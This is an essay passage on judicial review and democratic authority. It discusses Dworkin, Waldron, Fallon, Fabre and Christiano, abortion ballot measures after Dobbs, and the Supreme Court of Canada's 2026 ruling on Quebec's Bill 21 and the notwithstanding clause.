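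The flag salute fits this argument well. Suppose 96 of 100 families want their children to salute and four do not. If the salute is voluntary, every family gets what it wants for its own child. The 96 have a reason to make it compulsory only if they also want the other four families' children to salute, which is an external preference. Frankfurter's best answer would be that a silent classmate might weaken the ceremony's effect on the other children. A parent who worries about this has a preference about her own child, which Dworkin's argument would not exclude.

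The argument also has more general problems. H. L. A. Hart, in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979), denied that counting external preferences counts anyone twice. If a non-swimmer supports the pool, she has one preference and the town counts it once. Hart also thought Dworkin had misidentified what is wrong with taking away someone's freedom, which can be wrong even if nobody despises her. In the surgeon case, for example, all five patients want the young man's organs for themselves, so their preferences are entirely personal. If rights only corrected for external preferences, he would have no trump against them. Dworkin's idea that rights defeat ordinary social aims may still be correct, but this argument supports it only where people's preferences involve prejudice or moral disapproval.

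### Does democracy need more than a majority?

In *Freedom's Law* (1996), Dworkin argued that protecting rights can make a country more democratic. He rejected the view that democracy just means doing what most people want. In his view, a majority decision has authority over someone only if she is a full member of the community, which requires the others to show equal concern for her interests. For example, if terrorists let their hostage vote on whether to kill him, he would have no reason to respect the result.

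Dworkin concluded that a community becomes more democratic when judges strike down a law that denies someone equal concern. If the judges are wrong about the law, the community becomes less democratic, but a legislature that made the same mistake would do as much damage. He said this showed only that giving judges the last word is compatible with democracy, not that they should have it.

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, gives two replies. First, it still matters who decides a question about democracy. If a country excluded women from a vote on its electoral system, they could complain about being excluded even if the result was good. Second, Dworkin's condition for legitimate majority decisions is ambiguous. If it requires people to hold correct views about one another's rights, no country has ever met it. If it only requires them to take one another's rights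 seriously and try to get them right, many countries meet it, even when the majority makes a mistake.

Waldron's first reply is convincing. His second works for honest disagreements but is less comforting to someone harmed by a mistaken decision. Even if the Minersville school board thought carefully about religious freedom, Lillian Gobitas still had to leave her school.

### Waldron's four assumptions

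Waldron's target is strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a law. He has much less objection to weak review. British courts, for example, can declare that a law is incompatible with human rights, but the law stays in force unless Parliament or the government acts. His case against strong review applies to a society that meets four conditions:

1. It has a fairly elected legislature in reasonably good working order, and every adult can vote.
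2. It has independent courts, also in reasonably good order.
3. Most of its people and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. They disagree, in good faith, about what those rights are.

Like the town that disagrees about the medicine tax, such a society needs a procedure that both sides can accept. Waldron therefore compares courts and legislatures using two kinds of reasons. Outcome reasons concern which is more likely to decide correctly what rights people have, and process reasons concern who is entitled to take part in the decision.

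### Are judges better at it?

Defenders of courts often say that judges see how a law affects a real person. Waldron replies that by the time a case reaches a supreme court, the judges consider almost nothing about that person. Campaign groups choose plaintiffs who suit a general argument, and the judges discuss the issue in general terms. Legislators can hear about individual cases too, and can compare them with the situations of millions of other people.

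Waldron disagrees with a second claim, that a bill of rights focuses judges' minds. He thinks it distracts them, because they argue about how to interpret old and vague phrases. The gaps in a bill of rights can also mislead them. If it protects property but does not mention welfare, judges may give property too much weight and strike down laws that help the poor. Between 1880 and 1935 American courts struck down about 170 labour laws.

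Defenders of courts also argue that judges give reasons. Waldron answers that legislators do too, in debates that lawyers seldom study. He compares *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, with a 1966 debate on abortion in the British House of Commons. The Supreme Court's opinion is about fifty pages long, but only a few paragraphs address the moral importance of a woman's choice and the status of the fetus. Members of Parliament discussed both at length, and even those about to lose the vote praised the other side for listening to them.

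These examples show that legislatures can reason well and courts can reason badly, but not which is more typical. *Barnette* is a good example of the opposite. Jackson spent much of his opinion on whether a government may force people to profess a belief and what happens when it tries, while West Virginia's board had copied its reasons from a court.

Waldron claims only that the comparison of outcomes is inconclusive. He thinks the process reasons then decide the matter.

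### Nine judges also vote

Waldron imagines a citizen asking, after she loses a dispute about rights, why a few hundred legislators should decide it for everyone. The legislators can answer that she had the same vote as anyone else in choosing them. If she asks why they did not give more weight to the legislators who agreed with her, they can say that deciding by majority treats all legislators, and indirectly all voters, as equals.

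If nine judges made the decision, her questions are harder to answer. A president nominated the judges and the Senate confirmed them, so they have some connection to the voters, but a much weaker one than an election would give them. They also settle their disagreements by majority, so five votes beat four however good the arguments of the four are. The usual defence of majority decision is that it is fair to people with an equal claim to a say. That defence does not apply to judges, who, as Waldron puts it, "do not represent anybody."

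Someone could instead defend voting among judges with Condorcet's jury theorem, but the theorem favours legislatures, because a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer when each member is more likely to be right than wrong. In practice legislatures have a smaller advantage, since legislators who follow their party do not judge independently.

Waldron's point about voting is a strong objection to the claim, which Jackson made, that rights do not depend on any vote. It is a weaker objection to the view that judges are officials with a task, since three doctors might settle a diagnosis by two votes to one without claiming to represent the patient. But on that view judges would need to show that they are good at the task, so the question of outcomes would matter again.

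### Which majority?

Waldron thinks people talk about the tyranny of the majority too loosely. Anyone who loses a dispute about rights can call the result tyrannical, but losing a vote is not itself an injustice, and the majority may be right. Courts can be tyrannical too. He argues that majority support makes a tyrannical decision slightly less bad, because nobody was shut out of the vote.

Waldron distinguishes decisional majorities and minorities, the people who win or lose a vote, from topical ones, the people whose rights the vote is about. The danger is greatest when the two coincide, as when white legislators outvote Black legislators to keep privileges for white people. On many issues they do not coincide. On abortion, for example, men and women vote on both sides. In a society that meets the third and fourth conditions, Waldron expects people's opinions about rights to be fairly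 independent of what they stand to gain.

He gives a similar answer to Madison's complaint that majorities judge their own case. Someone has to make the final decision, and whoever does will be judging whether their own view should prevail. This is true but misses part of the complaint. Voters who shift a tax onto their neighbours pay less themselves, whereas a judge who upholds a tax on one kind of property may own none of the kind that is spared.

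The flag salute is the dangerous kind of case because the children whose rights were at stake belonged to a group with almost no political influence, and the people who made the rule had no religious objection to it. The country also did not meet Waldron's first condition in 1940, since southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. He could therefore accept *Barnette* without giving up his argument.

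### Fallon's two vetoes

Waldron assumes that judicial review is justified only if judges are better than legislators at identifying rights. Fallon (2008), in *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, disagrees. He grants, for the sake of argument, that judges are no better, but thinks some mistakes are worse than others. American federal juries, for example, must be unanimous to convict. A simple majority might reach the correct verdict more often, but it would convict more innocent people, which is worse than acquitting the guilty. Fallon thinks that a law that might violate a fundamental right should similarly have to get past both the legislature and the courts.

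In an invented example, 20 of 100 bills would violate a right and 80 would not. The legislature and the court each misjudge any bill 20% of the time, independently of each other, and either can block a bill.

| | Legislature alone | Legislature and court |
|---|---|---|
| Bills that violate a right and become law | 4 | 0.8 |
| Harmless bills blocked | 16 | 28.8 |
| Total mistakes | 20 | 29.6 |

Adding the court increases the total number of mistakes by almost half. It prevents 3.2 violations but also strikes down 12.8 harmless laws, so it is worthwhile if a violation is more than four times as bad as losing a harmless law.

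Fallon calls his case uneasy because it depends on several premises that he thinks are probably true but does not try to prove. It requires that courts sometimes notice dangers to rights that legislatures miss, and that passing laws is more likely to violate rights than failing to pass them. It also requires that some rights deserve extra protection, and that protecting them too much does less harm than protecting them too little. If all this holds, he argues, judicial review can also make a government more legitimate, since citizens have a reason to respect institutions that protect their rights well.

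Fallon's argument works best when only one side has a right at stake. Jackson stressed that the Witnesses' refusal did not interfere with anyone else's rights, so if the Court protected them too much, the worst result was a less impressive ceremony. With a law that limits working hours, both sides may have rights. If workers have a right to decent conditions, a court that protects employers' freedom of contract too strictly will leave the workers' right unprotected. Fallon accepts this and wants courts to intervene less when fundamental rights conflict.

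Alexander Kaufman and Michael Runnels reply to Waldron in *The Core of an Unqualified Case for Judicial Review* (2016), defending judicial review without Fallon's reservations. Such a defence has to succeed even in Waldron's well-ordered society, where citizens take rights seriously and courts have no special insight into them.

### Autonomy and the limits of democratic authority

The political philosopher Cécile Fabre argued in 2000 for placing some rights in a constitution that ordinary majorities cannot change. In her view, people have rights against one another because they have a strong interest in autonomy, or running their own lives. A legislature can damage that interest at least as badly as a neighbour can, so she thinks people need what Hohfeld called immunities, which deny the legislature the power to do so, as well as claims against one another.

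This is a good answer to anyone who bases democracy on autonomy. If people should have a vote because they are entitled to control their lives, it would be odd to let other people's votes take away most of that control. But Waldron can point out that everyone might agree to entrench freedom of religion and still disagree about whether it covers a refusal to salute the flag. Fabre's argument supports putting a right in a constitution more strongly than it supports letting judges decide what that right includes.

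In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people who disagree about justice need to settle their disputes in a way that everyone can see treats them as equals. Democracy does this by giving everyone an equal say. Someone who ignores a democratic decision because she is sure she knows better puts her own judgment above everyone else's, so she ordinarily has a duty to comply even if the decision is unjust.

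By the same reasoning, a majority that takes away some people's votes no longer treats them as equals, so its decision loses the authority that equality gave it. Christiano thinks this is also true when a majority denies people basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, or leaves them without enough to live on. Democratic authority also weakens when one group is outvoted nearly every time, because its members have little real influence.

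Christiano's account explains why Ruth is bound by the vote on the bins and why the settlers of Kansas could not bind the people they excluded. It is harder to apply to laws that treat everyone alike on paper. Every pupil in Minersville had to salute, and Frankfurter saw no inequality in that. Christiano could reply that the rule was no burden to most children but made a few betray their religion. That seems right, but reasonable people might disagree about how heavy a burden must be before a majority loses its authority.

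### When prejudice is entrenched

Waldron accepts that his argument fails when the legislature is badly unrepresentative or most people do not care about a minority's rights. He takes his main example from a 1938 footnote by Justice Stone, who dissented in *Gobitis* two years later. Stone suggested that courts should examine laws affecting "discrete and insular minorities" more closely, because prejudice can stop the political process from protecting them. Waldron takes "insular" to mean that a group shares too few interests with others to form alliances. A party that always loses because few people like its policies is not such a minority.

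Even then, he thinks judicial review is not always the answer, because judges may be as prejudiced as everyone else. In *Dred Scott* (1857), while Kansas was fighting over slavery, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban it in the territories. In 1944 the Court refused to protect Americans of Japanese descent from internment. By Fallon's reasoning, a court that shares the legislature's prejudices will miss the same violations, so a second veto adds no protection.

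Courts help most when some powerful people sympathise with the minority, and judges can act on that sympathy more safely than politicians who face re-election. But Waldron warns that elections will protect the minority better if ordinary people are more sympathetic than the elite. The Swiss evidence supports the case for review in one setting. The move from popular votes to councils, whose refusals courts could overturn, helped applicants most where hostility to immigrants was strongest.

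Over time, judicial review may also lead legislators to take rights less seriously because they expect judges to correct them, although Waldron admits that he does not know how often this happens. He also points out that the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation in the 1950s needed the Civil Rights Act, which Congress passed in 1964, to be effective. But Black children in segregated schools had good reason not to wait for Congress, and the Court's rulings may have made the Act easier to pass.

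### Abortion after *Dobbs*

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi abortion law, overruled *Roe* and returned the issue of abortion to voters and legislatures. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for five justices that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that a right to it was not deeply rooted in the nation's history. He added that women had political power, noting that they had cast 55.5% of the votes in Mississippi in the previous election. The three dissenters said they believed in "a Constitution that puts some issues off limits to majority rule".

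*Dobbs* follows the procedure Waldron prefers, but he would hardly praise its reasoning, since much of the opinion is about what the law said in the nineteenth century. Alito's figure shows only that women could outvote men if they all agreed. The women with the most at stake, those who need an abortion, are a small minority at any one time.

States have since held many votes on abortion. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Idaho measure failed — with LDS Church help — but voters deliver abortion-rights wins* (2026) reports that voters in more than ten states have passed measures protecting abortion since 2022. The table shows the results it gives for the four ballots held in November 2026, alongside some earlier ones.

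| State and date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kansas, August 2022 | Remove protection for abortion from the state constitution | Rejected, with 59% against |
| Ohio, November 2023 | Add a right to abortion | Approved, with 57% in favour |
| Florida, November 2024 | Add a right to abortion | Failed, with 57% in favour |
| Missouri, November 2024 | Add a right to abortion | Approved, with 52% in favour |
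| Missouri, November 2026 | Ban most abortions | Rejected |
| Virginia, November 2026 | Add a right to reproductive freedom | Approved |
| Nevada, November 2026 | Add a right to abortion, in a required second vote | Approved |
| Idaho, November 2026 | Lift a ban on nearly all abortions | Rejected |

These results count against the assumption that majorities will always vote to reduce rights. The Kansas supreme court had found a right to abortion in the state constitution, and voters chose to keep it. In Missouri, legislators proposed the ban that voters rejected, which shows how badly a legislature can represent its voters on a single issue. This is a problem for Waldron, who defends legislatures partly as a reasonable approximation to a vote of all the citizens.

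The wording and rules of a ballot also affected what a majority could achieve. KFF's *Abortion on the Ballot in 2026* (2026) notes that Missouri's proposal combined abortion with limits on gender-affirming care, so voters who wanted only one of the two could not vote for it separately. In Florida, a proposal needed 60% of the vote to pass, so 43% of voters blocked one that 57% supported. Requiring more than a simple majority is often a way to protect rights, but it protects whatever the law already says, which in Florida was a ban on most abortions after six weeks.

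Both sides can deny that these votes settled the moral question. Someone who thinks a woman has a right to end her pregnancy will say that she has it in Idaho as much as in neighboring Nevada. Someone who thinks a fetus has a right to life will say that the fetus had the most to lose but no vote in either state. Waldron could accept all this and still say that each state needs a law in the meantime. He could add that the losers can campaign to change it, but a woman in Idaho who is pregnant now can't wait for the next election.

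## Quebec's Bill 21: a legislature's power to set rights aside

Section 33 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, part of the constitution since 1982, lets an ordinary majority of legislators keep a law in force even if it conflicts with some of the Charter's rights. Americans who think their Supreme Court has misread the Constitution must instead amend it or wait for later justices to overrule the decision. Quebec used section 33, known as the notwithstanding clause, to protect a 2019 law that bars many public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada let nearly all of that law stand.

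### How the clause works

Canadian courts can normally strike down a law that limits a Charter right, unless the government shows that the limit is reasonable in a free and democratic society. Section 33 lets a legislature avoid that test:

1. The legislature must "expressly declare" in the law itself that the law, or part of it, operates despite particular sections of the Charter, in the wording reproduced in The Canadian Press' *QuickQuotes* (2026).
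2. It may name only section 2 and sections 7 to 15. Section 2 protects freedom of religion, expression, assembly and association. Sections 7 to 14 protect life, liberty and people facing the police or a trial, and section 15 protects equality.
3. While the declaration is in force, courts cannot strike the law down for conflicting with the sections it names.
4. The declaration lapses after five years at most, but the legislature can renew it as often as it likes.

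The Charter also normally requires an election at least every five years, so voters should have a chance to replace the legislators before each renewal.

A legislature cannot use the clause against the rights to vote and to stand for election (section 3), the right to move between provinces, or the rights of English and French speakers, including the right to schooling in a minority language. In Hohfeld's terms, Canadians have an immunity against laws that take away any Charter right, but a legislature has the power to lift that immunity for the sections the clause covers. In Germany, by contrast, no majority in parliament can lift the immunity of passengers on a hijacked airliner.

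Several provincial premiers feared that the Charter would give judges too much power, and in 1981 they accepted it only with an override clause. Quebec's government refused to sign the agreement. Its legislature now relies on the clause, although it never accepted the constitution that contains it.

### The law and the people it affects

Quebec's law, still usually called Bill 21, covers teachers, police officers, government lawyers and some other officials. People who had their jobs when the government introduced the bill may keep wearing religious symbols as long as they stay in the same post. Wells (2026), in *The Supreme Court's dissenters on the law's "terrible dilemma"*, says that the law's main effect is to keep Muslim women who cover their hair from teaching in public schools. In *Bill 21 in the Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), the English Montreal School Board similarly says that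 the qualified teachers it cannot hire are overwhelmingly Muslim women who wear the hijab.

Amrit Kaur, a Sikh who wears a turban, grew up in Quebec and hoped to teach in Montreal. *Ruling leaves questions about education* (Christou, 2026) reports that Kaur moved to British Columbia instead. Bill 21 also requires a Catholic teacher to take off her cross, but few Catholics believe their faith requires them to wear one. Like the flag salute in Minersville, the rule is the same for everyone and is almost no burden to most people.

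The National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, passed the law by 73 votes to 35. The governing party had won 74 of the 125 seats the year before with 37% of the vote, so the margin is poor evidence of what Quebecers wanted. But polls have generally found that most of them support the law.

Supporters of Bill 21 deny that they are trading away anyone's rights. In *Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), the Rassemblement pour la laïcité, a group that campaigns for secularism, argues that public employees must be neutral in appearance as well as in fact. It adds that some Muslim parents told the courts that a teacher in a hijab puts moral pressure on their children. If so, the children's freedom of conscience is also at stake, and protecting the teacher too much could harm them. This argument about children is serious, but it doesn't justify barring government lawyers from wearing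 turbans. Even in classrooms, a rule against promoting religion to pupils might deal with most of the problem.

### How the judges divided

Seven of the Supreme Court of Canada's nine judges heard the case, and the majority differed from question to question. The Court staff's summary, *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), names the judges in some of these majorities. *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding* (Wells and Hartery, 2026) names the judges in the others.

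| Question | Answer | Judges in the majority | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Quebec validly use the clause? | Yes | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Kasirer, Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin | Martin |
| Does the guarantee of sex equality in section 28 defeat the ban on symbols? | No | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Kasirer | Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin, Martin |
| Do minority-language school rights exempt English schools? | No | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Kasirer | Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin (Martin did not decide) |
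| May members of the legislature cover their faces? | Yes | All seven | None |
| May a court declare that a law protected by the clause conflicts with the Charter? | Yes | Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin, Kasirer, Martin | Wagner, Côté, Rowe |
| Should the Court do so here? | No | Wagner, Côté, Rowe, Martin | Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin, Kasirer |

Accounts of the vote on English schools differ. CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec's secularism law* (2026) reports it as five to two, which counts Martin with the majority, while Hartery says Martin left the point open.

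Quebec had used the clause before any court had ruled on the law. Chief Justice Richard Wagner held that this was valid because section 33 leaves the decision to legislators. In his view, a legislature does not need an earlier judgment to respond to, an especially important aim or any other justification. He followed *Ford*, a 1988 ruling that required little more than a list of the sections to be set aside.

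The last two rows of the table show a well-known hazard of voting on linked questions. Four of the seven judges thought the ban conflicted with the Charter, yet the Court made no declaration. Justices Andromache Karakatsanis, Michelle O'Bonsawin and Nicholas Kasirer wanted to declare that the ban conflicts with freedom of religion, freedom of expression and equality. According to Hartery, Justice Sheilah Martin would have made a declaration too if she had not already found a breach of section 28. She wanted to strike the ban down, so she saw no need for anything weaker and did not vote for a declaration. Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin also wanted to strike it down, but they voted for a declaration as well. If the judges had voted on a declaration after the ban had survived, it would presumably have passed by four to three.

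### Whether sex equality survives an override

Section 28 guarantees the Charter's rights equally to men and women "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". Wagner, joined by Justices Suzanne Côté and Malcolm Rowe, treated it as a guide to interpreting the other rights. On this view, once a legislature has set aside freedom of religion, men and women no longer have that right to hold equally. Kasirer agreed that section 28 does not block the notwithstanding clause. Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin called section 28 "the Charter's other notwithstanding clause" and would have struck down the ban because it burdens women's rights more than men's. Martin reached the same result in separate reasons.

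The drafting history favours the dissenters. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, explains that the 1981 draft of section 28 contained the words "except section 33", and that the draft of section 33 let legislatures override section 28 for some kinds of sex discrimination. Women's organisations campaigned against this, and the drafters deleted both passages. Wagner knew about the deletions but saw no sign that the campaigners wanted sex discrimination to rank above other kinds. He also objected that the dissenters' reading would create a hierarchy of rights, but as Macfarlane points out, section 33 already creates one by covering some rights and not others. It is hard to see what the campaigners achieved if legislatures can still do what the deleted words allowed.

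Even so, section 28 would be a strange protection for religious freedom. Suppose a ban kept 100 Muslim women and no men out of teaching. On the dissenters' view, it would be invalid. If the same ban also kept out 100 Sikh men, the women would have lost just as much but could no longer complain that it fell more heavily on women. Kaur's complaint, that she must give up either her turban or her career in Quebec, would be just as strong if everyone else in her position were a man.

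### An answer to judges' mistakes

Courts can be wrong about rights, and a legislature that cannot override them has to live with the mistake. In 1986 Saskatchewan used the notwithstanding clause to order striking government employees back to work, because the province's appeal court had held that freedom of association includes a right to strike. A year later the Supreme Court of Canada held that it did not, so the legislature had been right by the highest court's standard. In 2015 the Court reversed its position. Anyone who thinks judges should always have the last word has to explain which of these rulings should have been final.

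The clause might appeal to Waldron, who objects to courts having the final say over legislatures. But he has complained that its wording makes legislators seem to be setting a right aside when they may only think judges have misread it. The clause can also appeal to people who like Fallon's argument for a second veto but worry that courts would block many harmless laws.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of 100 bills would violate a right, and that the legislature and the court each misjudge any bill 20% of the time. The legislature passes 68 bills and the court rejects 16 of them. Only 3.2 of those 16 violate a right, so the court is wrong about four-fifths of the laws it rejects. If the legislature then reads the court's reasons, reviews the 16 laws and restores those it thinks harmless, again misjudging 20% of them, independently of its first attempt, the results are as follows.

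| Who decides | Laws in force that violate a right | Harmless bills blocked | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature alone | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Court has the last word | 0.8 | 28.8 | 29.6 |
| Legislature reconsiders after the court rules | 1.44 | 18.56 | 20 |

Reconsidering removes almost two-thirds of the violations that the legislature would have allowed on its own, without increasing total mistakes. But legislators do not usually judge their own laws afresh. If they restore everything they passed, the bottom row becomes the same as the top one.

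A pre-emptive override also produces the result in the top row, since the legislature acts before the court has ruled. Quebec could reply, probably correctly, that it could roughly predict the ruling from earlier cases and that waiting for it might have taken years. But legislators who predict that they will lose have not yet had to answer the court's reasons. Wagner may well be right that section 33 allows pre-emptive use, since its text mentions no earlier judgment, but it doesn't follow that Quebec was correcting anyone's error.

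### When most voters want the restriction

Defenders of the clause often rely on elections to prevent its abuse, and sometimes this works. In November 2022 Ontario used the clause to ban a strike by 55,000 school employees, then repealed the law within two weeks after other unions threatened to join them. The employees had allies in every part of the province.

Kaur and the teachers in Montreal have far fewer. Muslims make up about 5% of Quebec's population and Sikhs well under 1%. In *The Charter's Missing Safeguard*, Rovinsky (2026) argues that when a majority supports a restriction on a minority, electoral accountability can help keep it in place. A politician who listens to voters will then renew the law.

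Rovinsky's argument needs qualifying because elections, unlike referendums, can give some weight to how much people care. Suppose 60 of 100 voters like the law and 40 dislike it. If six of the supporters and ten of the opponents would change their vote over it, a party that promises repeal gains ten votes and loses six. But the extra votes help only in districts where they can change the result, and opposition to Bill 21 is strongest around Montreal, where parties that voted against it already do well.

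The affected group can also shrink as people leave the province. Lewandowski (2026), in *Loi 21*, reports that Éric Duhaime, the leader of Quebec's Conservatives, responded to the judgment by saying that Quebecers alone should decide how they live together. Kaur was a Quebecer when the law passed and, unlike Marcus Freeman in Kansas, had a vote. But people who move to another province to teach eventually lose their vote in Quebec. The remaining voters then decide on renewal without some of those who had the best reason to oppose it.

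The National Assembly has already renewed the override once. Wells, who dislikes the law, takes some comfort from Quebecers' debate about it and doubts that it will survive another decade. He admits this is little consolation for the people the law affects now. A teacher who finishes training at 22 might have to wait until she is 32 for a legislature that would let her take the job.

### What a declaration can do

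The kind of declaration that Karakatsanis, O'Bonsawin and Kasirer wanted would leave the ban in force and would not get Kaur a job in Montreal. Karakatsanis thought it could still "promote democratic accountability by informing citizens" that their representatives had overridden a right, as quoted in *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026). Voters could then consider the Court's opinion before the next renewal, which would bring a pre-emptive override closer to the bottom row of the table above.

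How useful such declarations are depends on why people support the law. A judge's explanation of why Bill 21 fails to respect everyone's rights might change the mind of someone who favours it because she believes it does, but would teach nothing to someone who knows that it restricts Muslim women's freedom and wants it to. The Rassemblement pour la laïcité calls such declarations personal opinions without legal effect and expects them to cause confusion. It also believes that the law would survive a full examination under the Charter. If it is right, it has something to gain from one.

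Quebec's history suggests that an unenforceable opinion can matter. In 1988 the province used the clause to keep a ban on outdoor commercial signs in languages other than French. In 1993 the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which could not strike the ban down, concluded that it violated freedom of expression. A few months later Quebec allowed other languages as long as French was predominant, and it did not renew the override. The committee's opinion may only partly explain the change, because the override was already close to its five-year expiry and English-speaking business owners were a larger and richer group than teachers who wear the hijab.

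British courts have more experience with declarations. In 2004 Britain's highest court declared that detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial was incompatible with human rights, and Parliament replaced the law within months. But after a Scottish court made a similar declaration in 2007 about the ban on prisoners' voting, Parliament kept the ban for years. People who win a declaration in Britain can also take their case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the government, but people in Quebec can't take Bill 21 to any comparable court.

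A declaration also has value even if it doesn't change the law. An override, like the vote on Ruth's car, might remove a right or only act against it. Karakatsanis and O'Bonsawin held that an override suspends rights without extinguishing them. On that view, Kaur still has her right, and Quebec is acting against it. Eric Freeman, a lawyer for the LGBT rights group Egale Canada, told Mach that it is valuable for an impartial judge to confirm "that you do have rights". If the judges are correct, Kaur is owed much more than an acknowledgment, but it would at least keep the majority from claiming that its vote had settled the matter.

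Even the power to make declarations is not secure. Hartery doubts that the four judges' view is a binding ruling, because all of them except Kasirer also voted to strike down the ban. In March 2027 nine judges will hear an appeal about a Saskatchewan law that requires parents' consent before schools use a pupil's preferred pronouns. Three of the nine have not given an opinion on declarations, and either side needs two more votes for a majority.

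### Why the vote has special protection

Bill 21 also required members of the National Assembly to keep their faces uncovered while carrying out their duties. All seven judges held that this violated section 3, which protects each citizen's right to play a meaningful part in elections and which the notwithstanding clause cannot override. Members may therefore cover their faces, although the ban still applies to public school teachers.

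The clause probably cannot override democratic rights because it depends on elections as its own safeguard. If a majority could suspend its opponents' right to vote for five years, those opponents could not help to defeat it before the renewal, and it could suspend their votes again. The town of 100 voters reduced itself to two free people in the same way. It would be odd to explain the exception by saying that democratic rights matter most to the people who have them, since one vote among several million rarely changes anything, and Kaur might reasonably have preferred teaching in Montreal to being able to vote.

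But this explanation also supports protecting rights outside section 3. Voters cannot hold a government to account if it bans critical newspapers or prevents its opponents from meeting, yet the clause applies to freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, which are both in section 2. A similar problem arose when Ontario limited what unions and other groups could spend on political advertising in the year before an election. A court struck the limits down in 2021 for violating freedom of expression, and the legislature passed them again under the clause. In 2025 the Supreme Court struck them down by five votes to four, holding that they also violated the right to vote by keeping voters less informed. Section 3 can thus protect some of the speech that voters need, but only if judges decide how far that protection extends, which is the kind of decision the clause was meant to take away from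 them.

The need for fair elections also cannot explain why language rights are exempt from the clause. Pierre Trudeau's federal government insisted on this exemption in 1981, partly to protect English speakers in Quebec and French speakers elsewhere, who could expect to be outvoted in their own provinces. The same reason applies to Quebec's Muslims and Sikhs, but nobody with comparable power bargained for them.
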